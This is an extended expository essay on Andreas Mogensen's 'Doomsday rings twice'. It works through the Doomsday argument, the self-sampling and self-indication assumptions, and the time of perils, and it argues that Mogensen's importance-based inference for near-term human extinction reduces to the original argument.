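# "Doomsday rings twice": Andreas Mogensen's argument from our importance to near-term extinction

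## Background: the original Doomsday argument and the idea of a decisive era

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Andreas Mogensen argues that our apparent importance is evidence that humanity will die out soon. The Global Priorities Institute at the University of Oxford published the paper in September 2019 as Working Paper No. 1-2019. Mogensen defines a person's importance, roughly, as the largest expected difference that person can make to the value of human history. People alive today seem very important because they can raise or lower the risk of human extinction. It would be extremely unlikely for us to be among the most important people in history if trillions of people came after us, but much less unlikely if hardly anybody did. We should therefore think it more likely that hardly anybody will, unless we have overestimated our power over the long-run future.

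The inference is surprising because it uses no new facts about nuclear arsenals or engineered viruses, yet on the paper's illustrative numbers it raises someone's confidence in early extinction from 5% to about 98%. The conclusion is also awkward for people who work on preventing extinction, since the belief that makes their work look so valuable also counts as evidence against humanity's survival.

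Mogensen calls this argument "Doomsday Redux" because it descends from the Doomsday argument of the cosmologist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie. Their argument starts from how early we come in the sequence of human births rather than from our importance. Both arguments use the same probabilistic reasoning, which is easier to see in the older one.

### Updating by odds

*Summary*, Riley Harris's plain-language guide to the paper, begins with the example of two people holding hands. When you see them, you become more confident that they are a couple, because couples hold hands more often than other pairs do.

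Some invented numbers illustrate how large the update should be. Suppose you initially put the odds that these two are a couple at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and that couples hold hands on 30% of their walks and other pairs on 1%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other, here 30% over 1%, or 30. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives new odds of 30 to 4, a probability of about 88%. Evidence can strongly favour one hypothesis even if it is improbable on both, as hand-holding is here, because the size of the update depends only on the ratio.

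To do the same with a fact about yourself, you need to know how probable it was that this fact would be true of you. The usual tool is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the principle that you should reason as if you were randomly drawn from a set of observers called your reference class. This class might be all humans who ever live, though philosophers disagree about who belongs in it. If a tenth of the class has some property, then before checking you should be 10% confident that you have it.

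In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Nick Bostrom treats SSA purely as a rule for setting conditional probabilities. He does not assume an actual lottery of souls. His example is a person who doesn't know whether Sweden or the United States has more inhabitants. If that person discovers they are Swedish, this is weak evidence that Sweden has more. Anyone who can look up the populations can ignore this evidence, but it points in the right direction for most of the people who might use it.

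### The original Doomsday argument

In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) put the idea in terms of our position among all the humans who will ever live. Because the population has grown so fast, roughly one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived is alive now. If the species died out shortly, our position would be ordinary. If it went on to colonise the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one human in ten million would have lived at the same time as us. Leslie thought we should be reluctant to believe ourselves so exceptional when a more mundane explanation is available.

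Mogensen's version of the calculation has only two hypotheses. Under H1, which represents early extinction, there will be 100 billion humans in total. Under H2, which represents a long future, there will be 100 trillion. The evidence is your birth rank, your place in the order of all human births, which Mogensen sets at exactly 60 billion.

Suppose that the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids leads you to give H1 a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, the chance of having any particular birth rank is one divided by the total number of humans, provided that the total is large enough for the rank to exist. That chance is one in 100 billion on H1 and one in 100 trillion on H2, so your birth rank is 1,000 times as likely on H1. Multiplying the odds for H1 by 1,000 gives 1,000 to 19, which raises your credence in early extinction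 from 5% to just over 98%.

The answer would be the same for any birth rank up to 100 billion, not just 60 billion, and for any pair of totals a thousandfold apart. Ken Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, uses totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion and gets the same ratio. The starting credence matters more. Someone who began with a 1% credence in early extinction would end at about 91%, and someone who began at 0.1% would end at about even odds.

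The paper's head count doesn't match current estimates. The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, nearly 7% of whom were alive that year. By that figure, H1 is already false if taken literally. The estimate is rough because it relies on assumed birth rates for prehistory, which left no records. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* reaches about 93 billion by one method and more than 140 billion by another, and treats only the order of magnitude as meaningful.

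Mogensen's round numbers are best read as illustrations, and a more realistic H1 changes the result little. If H1's total is 200 billion and H2 stays the same, the odds are 500 to 19 in favor of H1, a probability of about 96%, which Harris also gives. At the birth rate the Population Reference Bureau projects up to 2035, humanity would take about six more centuries to reach 200 billion, so H1 would still mean extinction on the timescale that worries Mogensen.

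A world with only two possible futures is also artificial. Critics of the original argument have suggested that the shift fades once we admit a range of possible totals. Bostrom replies that in the critics' own example, which treats every total up to about two trillion as equally likely at the start, learning your birth rank still cuts the expected total by more than 43%. The argument cannot supply the starting probabilities, which have to come from looking at the dangers themselves. So the most the argument could show by itself is that early extinction is more likely than we had thought.

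Even Leslie raised the estimated risk of extinction by less than the two-hypothesis calculation would suggest. In the 1996 article, Leslie's estimate of the risk within five centuries rises from about 5% to 40%. Smith (1998), in a critical notice, reports a figure of 30% from Leslie's book. According to Smith, Leslie did not go higher because the universe may well be indeterministic to a significant extent, which Leslie took to weaken the argument.

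### How the Self-Indication Assumption cancels the shift

Bostrom says he has encountered over a hundred objections to the Doomsday argument. The one that matters most for Mogensen's paper is that the calculation above is valid but starts from the wrong odds.

If you knew only that you exist, a future with 100 trillion people would contain a thousand times as many people you could be as one with 100 billion. On the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you should therefore increase your prior credence in a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies. In the example, this multiplies the odds for H2 by 1,000, from 19 to 1 to 19,000 to 1. Learning your birth rank then multiplies them by 0.001, returning them to 19 to 1. The probability of early extinction is therefore 5%, as the ordinary evidence suggested.

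| What you take into account | Odds of H2 to H1 | Credence in H1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence only | 19 to 1 | 5% |
| Ordinary evidence and birth rank | 0.019 to 1 | 98.1% |
| Ordinary evidence and SIA | 19,000 to 1 | 0.005% |
| Ordinary evidence, SIA and birth rank | 19 to 1 | 5% |

The two effects cancel exactly whatever the two totals are, because SIA multiplies by the same number of observers that SSA divides by. They also cancel whichever reference class you choose, as long as you use the same one for both steps. The physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks first raised an objection of this kind in 1992, and others soon worked out that the cancellation is exact. Dieks (2001) called the Doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective".

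Olum uses a thought experiment to illustrate the disagreement over whether we should accept SIA. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

Leslie and Bostrom put the probability of heads at about 99%. The coin was fair, so you begin at one half, and a low room number is certain on heads but has only a 1 in 100 chance on tails. Olum answers one half. He argues that you should already have been 99% confident of tails before looking at the door, because tails creates a hundred times as many people, and that seeing the low number brings the probability back to one half.

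Olum then describes two laboratory versions on which everyone ought to agree. In one, the experimenter fills the rooms by drawing at random from a large pool of volunteers, so being picked is strong evidence for tails, and Olum's answer is right. In the other, the experimenter has promised you a place whichever way the coin falls. Being picked is then no evidence either way, and Leslie and Bostrom's answer is right. Olum thinks our own existence resembles the draw from the pool, since otherwise you would have to suppose that you, unlike most of the other people in a long human future, were bound to exist. Bostrom denies that there is a pool, because only people who exist can treat themselves as samples, and you could never have learnt that you had not been picked.

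The dispute is still open. Bostrom rejects SIA, mainly because it favours populous worlds whenever birth rank is unknown. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) criticise SIA on similar grounds in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, and defend a method that, like the Doomsday argument, lowers the probability of large human totals, with nothing to offset this. But many philosophers think that SIA, or something close to it, defeats the original argument, so that being born early is no cause for alarm. Mogensen agrees that the original argument fails, but maintains that the importance argument survives.

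### Danger now, safety later

Unlike the original Doomsday argument, the importance argument needs a reason to think that people alive now matter more than those who will come later. Mogensen takes this reason from a view of history that several writers had already described, in which humanity is passing through a short period of unusually high extinction risk and will be lastingly safe if it survives. Such a period is usually called the time of perils.

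The phrase "the time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) observed that ours is the first species on Earth able to wipe itself out, and also the first able to travel to other planets. The same technology brought both abilities, within a few centuries of each other. Sagan imagined many planetary civilisations reaching this point. Some set limits on what they may do and get through the period safely, while others perish. Once the survivors had settled several worlds, a catastrophe on one would probably spare the rest. Sagan wrote that "our leverage on the future is high just now".

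Leslie held a similar view alongside the Doomsday argument. In a passage from *The End of the World* that Mogensen quotes, Leslie describes the next century and a half as "a period of grave danger", after which humanity would have an excellent chance of lasting for many more millennia. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit gave the idea its other famous name in *On what matters* (2011): "We live during the hinge of history." He thought that humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" if people acted wisely over the next few hundred years, and that our descendants could then spread through the galaxy. Parfit had long held this opinion, and MacAskill (2020) points to a remark in his earlier *Reasons and Persons* that already ranked the next few centuries as more important than any others. MacAskill's paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, defines the hinge differently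 and denies that we live at it.

High risk now would set us apart only if lasting safety followed, leaving later generations with much less to decide. Without that safety, they might face just as much risk as we do. In Mogensen's set-up, H1 corresponds to humanity failing to get through the time of perils and H2 to humanity getting through it.

How unusual this makes us depends on whether we count moments or people. Sagan calculated that a visitor arriving on Earth at a random moment would have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of landing in the critical period. But SSA samples people, and our era is very crowded. If history stopped today, the people now living would make up roughly 7% of everyone ever born. They are a tiny minority only if very many people are still to come.

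Sagan had considered a doomsday argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who estimated humanity's prospects from its age by assuming that we do not live at a special time. Sagan found that the argument had "a strange, vaporish quality" and objected that our time is special in ways that affect our survival. New weapons make the near future more dangerous than Gott's method implies, and spaceflight makes the distant future more promising. Sagan therefore saw the peculiarity of the present as a reason to distrust such forecasts, whereas Mogensen uses it as evidence for a new one.

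## Mogensen's argument, and the beliefs one could give up instead

The importance argument replaces birth rank with how much you could change the course of history. Mogensen says in his opening footnote that someone else suggested the core intuition to him and that others had discussed it informally, but the names are all redacted in the working paper.

### What importance measures

Each possible consequence of a person's action has a value-difference, which is the gap between the value of human history given that consequence and its value if the person had made no difference to events. Only the size of the gap counts, not whether it is good or bad. The action's expected value-difference is the sum of these gaps, each multiplied by the probability of its consequence on the person's own evidence. The person's importance is the highest expected value-difference among all the actions open to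 them.

Suppose we count value in lives, and a campaigner for nuclear disarmament has a one in 100 million chance of turning H1, the early extinction with 100 billion people, into H2, the long future with 100 trillion. H2 has 99.9 trillion more lives, so this chance adds about a million lives to the campaigner's importance. If the campaign also has a one in 200 million chance of backfiring and turning H2 into H1, that adds another half a million, because the definition of importance counts good and bad effects alike. The campaigner's importance is then at least 1.5 million lives, although the expected good is only half a million. Bostrom, whom Mogensen cites, values a one in 100 million cut in existential risk at about 100 million lives rather than a million, because he assumes a larger future.

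Importance measures a person's power to change the odds of extinction, not their success in preventing it. Someone who could have reduced the risk but didn't is as important as someone who did. A person who does everything right is important even if humanity would have survived anyway. The argument needs this feature because if only people who actually saved the future counted as important, nobody would be important on H1, and our importance would prove that humanity survives.

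Ignoring whether effects are good or bad fits poorly with Mogensen's view of earlier centuries. He thinks people then were less important because, although they may have shaped later technologies and institutions, they couldn't do so reliably or predictably. But unpredictable effects don't cancel out if we add up only their sizes. A clerk in 1900 who realised that small choices might help or harm a vast future, with no way of telling which, would count as very important. Net expected value would fit Mogensen's view better, and the calculation would work the same way.

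### The premises and the calculation

Mogensen's route from importance to extinction has five premises:

- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) holds, with all humans as the reference class.
- We live in the time of perils.
- People alive now can affect how it ends, for example by campaigning for disarmament or spreading awareness of the risks from synthetic biology.
- Ten billion people will live during the time of perils, and all of them share our level of importance, whether H1 or H2 is true.
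- Nobody else reaches that level, because earlier people could not predictably affect humanity's survival and later people will have much less resting on them.

These ten billion people make up the top 10% of humanity on H1 but only the top 0.01% on H2. Imagine making 200,000 draws, each time picking a future according to your starting credences and then a random person from that future. With a 5% credence in H1, you would draw from H1 10,000 times, and 1,000 of those draws would land on someone as important as us. You would draw from H2 190,000 times, and only 19 of those draws would land on such a person. Of the 1,019 draws that match what you know about yourself, 1,000 come from H1, which gives early extinction a probability of 98.1%. The likelihood ratio is 1,000, the same as for birth rank.

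With Harris's total of 200 billion people on H1, we are in the top 5% rather than the top 10%, and the answer is again about 96%.

Ten billion looks too low for a period that could last centuries. On the Population Reference Bureau's figures, the people alive in 2022 and those born by 2050 already total nearly 12 billion. If the group is equally large on both hypotheses, its size makes no difference because, as Harris notes, it appears in both fractions and cancels. But it is doubtful that the sizes are equal, because extinction might cut the time of perils short. If 10 billion people had our importance on H1 and 30 billion had it on H2, the ratio would be 333 and the probability of early extinction would still be about 95%.

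The conclusion depends far more on the last premise. If just 1% of the people in H2 were as important as us, the ratio would fall to 10, and the probability of early extinction would rise only to about 34%. So anyone who wants to resist the conclusion should look for reasons to think our importance is less rare than it seems.

### Does the conclusion undercut the evidence?

The argument might also seem to defeat itself. We are important because so many people could come after us, yet we infer from our importance that they probably won't. On the paper's numbers, the update lowers the expected number of humans from about 95 trillion to about 2 trillion. Mogensen does not test whether we would still rank as highly after the update, but his numbers allow a rough check.

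How far our importance falls depends on what we can do. An action that moves a fixed amount of probability from H1 to H2, such as one in 100 million, is still worth about a million lives after the update, because the difference between the two futures is as large as before. Other actions remove one danger among many, which does little good if another danger would kill everyone anyway. The value of these actions is roughly proportional to humanity's overall chance of survival. That chance drops from 95% to 1.9%, so their value drops about fiftyfold.

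Later people would still not overtake us in importance. Someone living safely in H2 knows that humanity survived, so their expected future does not shrink as ours does. In the worst case, they would match us if they could change the risk of extinction by a fiftieth as much as we can. But on the time of perils view, they have hardly any risk to change. If the risk is 15% in our century and one in 100,000 in theirs, they have 1/15,000 as much to remove. The same ten billion people would therefore still be the most important, and the calculation holds. We should not repeat it with the new odds, since that would count the same evidence twice.

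This check treats importance as depending on what is at stake given our evidence, regardless of how many people will actually exist. Mogensen (2022) draws a similar distinction in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, in reply to MacAskill. Someone who thinks humanity may well die out soon can still believe that the expected future population is astronomical, but can't be confident that the actual population will be.

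The update also caps the expected population. If we make the population under H2 a million times larger, our importance becomes a million times stronger as evidence against H2, and the expected total stays at about 2 trillion. An older proposal by the economist Robin Hanson is similar. Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses it in *Pascal's Muggle* as a "leverage penalty" on the prior probability that one person can affect enormous numbers of others. If a stranger offers to save a vast number of lives in return for money, the penalty makes the offer's credibility depend on the stranger's evidence and not on the number of lives. Mogensen does not mention Hanson's proposal.

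### If the danger lasts, or comes back

After defending the inference, Mogensen asks which of our other beliefs we could revise to avoid its conclusion. One is the belief that the danger will pass. If extinction risk stays near its present level for as long as there are people, most people will face about the same threat we do.

This is little comfort. Mogensen considers a 15% risk of extinction per century plausible. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of extinction would be over 50% within 450 years and over 99% within 3,000. At the birth rate the Population Reference Bureau projects up to 2035, about 135 million a year, humanity could expect only 80 or 90 billion more births. That would bring the total number of people ever born to about 200 billion, the figure in Harris's version of H1.

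The 15% figure is shaky. Mogensen cites Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), but the median answer there for extinction before 2100 is 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom informally surveyed participants at a conference in Oxford, and they advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". Forecasters in a 2022 tournament gave much lower figures. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median domain expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record on short-range questions, put it at 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) does give 15% as the median expert forecast for this century if AI progresses rapidly by 2030, but that forecast is for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people, which humanity could survive.

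Even a lower permanent risk of 1% a century would make a long future unlikely. Humanity would have an even chance of dying out within about 7,000 years, and could expect fewer than 1.5 trillion further births. Reaching H2's 100 trillion would take about 740,000 years at the projected birth rate. To have even odds of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the average risk below about 0.01% a century.

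Writers disagree about whether risk will fall that far. In a passage quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman argues that risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because wealth and technology will protect us from natural disasters. According to Harris's summary, the philosopher David Thorstad examines three arguments for a time of perils and finds them unconvincing. If Thorstad's doubts are right, the importance argument loses a premise, but unless we have some other reason to expect safety, we also lose our reason to expect a long future.

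Mogensen also considers a future in which risk falls to almost nothing for a very long time and then rises again. A rise like this seems inevitable, because the stars will stop shining after about 10<sup>14</sup> years, and proton decay will make carbon-based life impossible after about 10<sup>40</sup> years. If enough people are alive near those limits, the average risk humans face over all of history might not be far from 15%. Our level of danger would then be ordinary, even though a long, safe period lay just ahead of us.

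A late rise in risk would make us typical in the danger we face, but our importance would still be unusual, so the argument would remain intact. The people living near the end may have no way of stopping what threatens them. Even if they could delay it, they would have far fewer future lives to save than we do. Suppose, for illustration, that only 100 billion more people could live after the last crisis in H2. A given reduction in risk during that crisis would be worth about a thousandth of what it is worth today.

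### If we are nearly powerless

The revision that does avoid the conclusion of near-term extinction is a lower estimate of our own influence. The time of perils might be real and its outcome might matter enormously, even though nothing you or I do affects it. Mogensen suggests that our efforts may come to nothing in the complex networks and sluggish institutions they have to pass through. He compares us to a herd of triceratops watching the asteroid come in. Our level of importance would then be fairly common among later generations, so it would be little evidence of how many of them there will be.

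For this to be true, we would need to have very little influence over the outcome. With 99.9 trillion lives at stake, even a one in a trillion chance of changing it is worth about a hundred lives. But one in a trillion may be a reasonable estimate for an ordinary person. If the ten billion people in the time of perils could together cut the risk by one percentage point, and each contributed equally, each would cut it by one in a trillion. Many people in a safe future might be able to do a hundred lives' worth of good by ordinary means. It is harder to believe that presidents and weapons designers have so little influence.

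To escape the argument this way, we have to believe that our actions hardly change the odds. It isn't enough that we can't predict our effects, because Mogensen's definition ignores whether our actions raise or lower the odds.

Mogensen does not settle whether to accept the conclusion or give up the belief in our influence. He writes, "I don't know, though I lean toward the latter." Someone can also divide their credence between the two. The following illustration, which is not in the paper, adds a third hypothesis, H3, in which the future has 100 trillion people, as in H2, but we are powerless to affect humanity's survival.

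The evidence now has to be that we *seem* important, since on H3 we are not. Suppose that 10% of the people in H3 wrongly seem as important as we do, while on H1 and H2 only the ten billion people who are important seem so. The last column shows each starting credence multiplied by the share of people who seem important on that hypothesis, rescaled so that the results add up to one.

| Hypothesis | Starting credence | People who seem this important | Final credence |
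|---|---|---|---|
| H1: early extinction | 5% | 10% | 49.6% |
| H2: long future we can influence | 90% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| H3: long future we cannot influence | 5% | 10% | 49.6% |

H2 loses almost all of its credence, although it started with 90%. H1 and H3 end up equally probable because they started that way and the evidence is equally likely on both. The result would be less alarming to someone who started out more doubtful of our influence. With starting credences of 5%, 45% and 50% in H1, H2 and H3, early extinction ends at only about 9%.

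MacAskill suggests that people easily misjudge their place in history because they notice the significance of what is happening around them much more readily than that of distant events. His example is Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to unify the world by conquest at once because "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." We can't tell from an anecdote whether 10% of the people in H3 would make this mistake. If only 1% did, the probability of early extinction would end up at about 89%.

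The table also assumes that nobody makes this mistake in H2, which is hard to justify if it is common in H3. If 1% of the people in H2 wrongly seemed important too, with everything else as in the table, H2 would keep about 48% of the credence and the probability of early extinction would rise to only about 26%.

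## Does the argument escape the flaw in the original?

Someone who accepts SIA can ignore their birth rank, because the extra prior credence SIA gives to H2 exactly offsets the shift towards H1. The likelihood ratio for importance is also 1,000, so SIA seems to offset that shift too. Mogensen spends about half of the paper arguing that it doesn't.

### The reference-class objection

Mogensen first sets aside an objection of Bostrom's that is unrelated to SIA. SSA gives different answers depending on which group you treat as your reference class, because a property that is common in one group may be rare in another. Bostrom trusts the answer only if it depends on very weak assumptions about the class. The original Doomsday argument fails this test. If your reference class ends with the time of perils, it has the same members on H1 and H2, and your birth rank favours neither. The importance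 argument fails the test too, since the ten billion people with our importance would make up 10% of that class on both hypotheses.

Mogensen replies that anyone who learns from frequencies has to choose a reference class. An insurer, for instance, has to decide whether to treat a new customer as a young driver, a rural driver or a nurse. The Doomsday argument therefore has "too many eligible partners in crime" for the objection to succeed. Mogensen offers this as a reason to set the objection aside and doesn't present it as a refutation.

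The comparison makes the Doomsday argument look stronger than it is. An insurer can look up which classification best predicts accidents, but we could not use any record to decide whether to count descendants who have computers in their brains in the reference class. Neal (2006), who gives this example in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, thinks that the choice of class "reflects an ethical judgement, if it reflects anything", and so should have no bearing on whether humanity will colonise the galaxy. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, separates credences that are purely about where you are in the world from those that only look that way, and argues that we are never rationally required to set the first kind in any particular way. If that is right, no one is rationally required to accept either argument on the basis of SSA.

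Brewer and colleagues are less worried about the choice of reference class, because they find that any sufficiently large class leads to the same substantive conclusions. But a class large enough for a question about the total number of humans must include people in the far future, and whether to include them is the point in dispute. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, reject Olum's defence of SIA but still hold that the original argument is inconclusive. Anyone who agrees that it is inconclusive because of the reference-class problem should find the importance argument inconclusive too.

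### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Mogensen takes the appeal to SIA more seriously, but SIA has a problem, which Bostrom illustrates with a story. Physicists have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates, which the evidence supports equally. T1 implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and T2 implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them they don't need to. Given SIA, she says, T2 is already a trillion times as likely as T1. In the Doomsday argument, knowing our birth rank offsets this kind of shift toward larger populations, but it can't do so here because the philosopher doesn't know her place in the order of all observers.

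Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, defends SIA by showing that the philosopher doesn't need to know her birth rank. Any property will do if you know you have it and the same number of people have it on both hypotheses. Monton's example is being alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, between 20:41 and 20:42 GMT on 9 April 2002. One person had this property whether 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, so by SSA Monton was 1,000 times as likely to be that person if the smaller total is correct. The philosopher can do the same with any region of space-time whose population is the same on T1 and T2. By SSA, she was a trillion times as likely to find herself there on T1, which cancels the advantage that SIA gives T2 and leaves the two theories equally likely.

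Mogensen simplifies this further. The philosopher only needs to know that "I am here now", not her address, where "here now" refers to a place and time that she alone occupies on either theory. People know this much in any realistic situation, so they can always cancel the extra weight SIA gives to worlds with more people.

Unfortunately, this seems to bring back the original Doomsday argument. Ordinary evidence puts the odds of H1 to H2 at 1 to 19. SIA changes them to 1 to 19,000, and "I am here now" changes them back to 1 to 19. If you then learn your birth rank, the odds rise to 1,000 to 19, because the SIA shift that would have offset this update has already been cancelled.

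### Why birth rank adds nothing

Mogensen blocks that last step with an observation from Bradley, who defends the Doomsday argument. In *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, Bradley objected that Monton's method relies on implicit knowledge of birth rank. If you know that someone occupies your spot even if H1 is true, you also know that you were born before anyone who exists only if H2 is true. Mogensen calls this property K. Everyone has K if H1 is true, but only 0.1% of people have it if H2 is true, so K favors H1 with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Mogensen agrees with Bradley but calls the point "a Pyrrhic victory" for the Doomsday argument, because it means that by knowing your location you already know everything about your birth rank that bears on extinction.

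The first of the proof's two steps is that your location entails K, and a fact that follows from what you already know can't change your credences. Suppose a witness reports that a mugger wore a blue jumper. It follows that the witness reported either a blue jumper or a green elephant, but pointing this out doesn't strengthen the case for the jumper.

The second step is that your location screens off your birth rank, meaning that once you know K, learning your exact birth rank doesn't change the probability of early extinction. Being the 60 billionth human entails K and has the same likelihood ratio as K. So, given that you are among the first 100 billion people, you are equally likely to be the 60 billionth on H1 and on H2.

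This conclusion is stronger than that of the usual appeal to SIA, which treats birth rank as evidence for early extinction but offsets it. On Mogensen's account, birth rank is no evidence for someone who already knows where they are. The presumptuous philosopher, by contrast, knows that she is here now but not that she was born before everyone who exists only on T2, so learning her birth rank could still give her a reason to favour T1.

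### Why importance is meant to be different

Mogensen thinks that our importance still counts as evidence because our location does not entail it. You can work out from "I am here now" that you have K, but not that you are more important than everyone who exists only on H2. Your importance is therefore new evidence, and you can't use SIA to cancel it, since you have already used SIA to cancel your location. The odds of early extinction rise from 1:19 to 1,000:19. Harris explains the argument the same way, calling our importance "an additional piece of evidence".

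One worry is that we seem to infer our importance from our location, since we think we are important because we live on Earth during the time of perils. Mogensen first replies that living then does not guarantee importance, because we might be powerless. His main reply is that it matters how you describe the location. "Here now" refers to a place on Earth during the time of perils, but you could know that you are here now without knowing that you are on Earth or in the time of perils, just as someone waking from a coma knows they are here now without knowing the year. Mogensen allows that a more informative description of your location might screen off your importance.

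Mogensen also addresses the worry that it may seem arbitrary for SIA to cancel location and not importance. He answers that it could cancel either, but that cancelling both would count SIA twice. We learn our location first, so SIA cancels that. If someone learned their importance first, SIA would cancel the importance, and learning their location would then raise the probability of extinction. The final odds are 1,000 to 19 either way, so the order doesn't affect the argument. But the answer requires location and importance to be separate pieces of evidence, each worth a factor of 1,000.

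### Testing the claim with the paper's own numbers

On Mogensen's own assumptions, your importance gives no evidence for early extinction beyond what K already gives. The following calculation is not in the paper but uses only its numbers. Whether H1 or H2 is true, ten billion people have our importance, and all of them live during the time of perils. They would all exist on H1, so they all have K. On either hypothesis, then, 10% of the first 100 billion people are as important as us. Once you know that you have K, you are equally likely to be important on H1 and H2, so learning that you are important leaves the odds at 1 to 19 and the probability of early extinction at 5%.

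Mogensen puts all ten billion of the important people in H2 among the first 100 billion humans, so K and importance are not independent evidence. If they were, only ten million of those important people would be among the first 100 billion, and having both properties would be a million times as likely on H1 as on H2. Instead, the chance of having both is 10% on H1 and 0.01% on H2. This ratio of 1,000 is the same as for either property alone, and SIA cancels it completely whichever you discover first.

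Mogensen is right that location does not entail importance, but it doesn't entail your exact birth rank either. Nobody can work out from "I am here now" that they are the 60 billionth human. Mogensen still counts birth rank as screened off because it entails K and has the same likelihood ratio as K. Given his assumptions, importance meets both conditions, so the second step of his proof works equally well with importance in place of birth rank. The point about how you describe your location doesn't help. Someone who knows only that they are here now would learn something about themselves by discovering that they are important, but nothing about how long humanity will last.

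Rejecting SIA doesn't rescue the argument either, because it makes importance redundant. With SSA alone, birth rank already raises the probability of early extinction from 5% to 98.1%, and learning that we are important doesn't change it. Importance could change the probability only for someone who knew they were important but didn't know they had K.

The paper has drawn few direct replies, and none of them appears to make this objection. But Neal had the main idea in 2006, when he pointed out that the only real role of birth rank in the Doomsday argument is to pick out a set of people that includes you and whose size you know. Someone who knew no archaeology might have little idea of their birth rank, but could still know that they were among the roughly one billion people born between the invention of nuclear weapons and the first Moon landing. That would be enough to run the argument.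 Mogensen's ten billion important people are another set of this kind.

Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, reaches a similar conclusion through a parody. A teacher reasons that Copernicus taught us not to think we are at the centre of things, so we can't be in the middle of history. Since 109 billion people have been born, the teacher is 95% confident that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion. Lacki then shows that if you somehow knew only your distance from the middle of history, or from any other point in it, and applied SSA to that distance, you would have to penalise large populations just as the Doomsday argument does. All these arguments depend on SSA, not on anything special about being early.

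### When do decisive eras come?

The argument can still work without the assumption that the most important people always come early. They have to come early on H1, because nobody comes later, but on H2 they might live at any point in a history of 100 trillion people. Let *q* be the probability, given H2, that the ten billion most important people are among the first 100 billion. Mogensen's assumptions amount to setting *q* at 1.

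If someone already knows that they have K, their chance of also being among the most important people is 10% on H1 and *q* times 10% on H2. Learning that they are important therefore multiplies the odds of H1 by 1/*q*. The updates from SIA and K cancel, so the probability of early extinction is 1/(1 + 19*q*). The results below are again not Mogensen's.

| *q* | When the most important people live in a long future | Probability of early extinction |
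|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always among the first 100 billion | 5% |
| 0.1 | Among the first 100 billion in one case out of 10 | 34% |
| 0.01 | Among the first 100 billion in one case out of 100 | 84% |
| 0.001 | Equally likely to be anywhere in history | 98% |

The last row gives Mogensen's original answer, even with SIA. So the importance argument could still work for someone who thinks the decisive era of a long history is no more likely to come near the beginning than at any other point. Sagan's case for a time of perils is a reason to doubt this, because it places the danger before the settlement of other planets. MacAskill and his critics disagree partly about how likely the most important era is to come early.

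Even a low *q* may not help. Mogensen's starting credence of 5% is supposed to reflect the ordinary evidence about the risks we face, including the fact that humanity developed nuclear weapons and synthetic biology early, within roughly its first 100 billion births. Anyone who used this fact to arrive at 5% would be counting it twice if they then divided by *q*.

The ordinary evidence does not include the claim that nobody after us will be as important as we are, but we haven't observed that either. It is a prediction about what would happen if H2 were true. If we doubt it, we should become less confident that we are among the most important people in history, rather than more confident that humanity will die out.

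### Conditioning on everything you know

Neal's method reaches the same results without SSA, SIA or a reference class. You take everything you remember, even the name of your kindergarten teacher, and ask how probable it is on each hypothesis that someone with exactly those memories exists. If history up to now is equally likely to have happened on H1 and H2, then your memories are too, including what you know about your birth rank and your importance, and the probability of early extinction stays at 5%. If an era like ours is less likely to come early in a long history, your memories are only *q* times as probable on H2 as on H1, which gives the formula above. Any support the importance argument still gives to early extinction then comes from ordinary evidence about when dangerous eras occur.

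Like SIA, Neal's rule favors crowded universes, because more observers make it more likely that someone has your memories. Neal defends this result when the theories being compared disagree about how densely observers are spread through the universe. He thinks the Presumptuous Philosopher case supports no clear conclusion when they disagree about the universe's size.

Brewer and colleagues also consider all of a person's details together, but keep the factor of one over the total population that drives the original Doomsday argument. They say that if they included a factor for SIA, a second factor of one over the population, from birth rank, would cancel it. This second factor looks like the extra one that Mogensen wants, but it doesn't come from importance, which would be just one more of the person's details. On Mogensen's numbers, their method would put the probability of early extinction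 at 98% both before and after taking importance into account.

Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the original Doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. In one example, a nuclear device will destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. If humanity faces few other threats and would otherwise have a very long future, someone who uses SSA without SIA should expect the generator to pick 47. With Mogensen's totals of 100 billion and 100 trillion people, they should be about 95% sure of it. Adelstein finds this absurd and thinks only SIA gives the sensible answer of one in 50.

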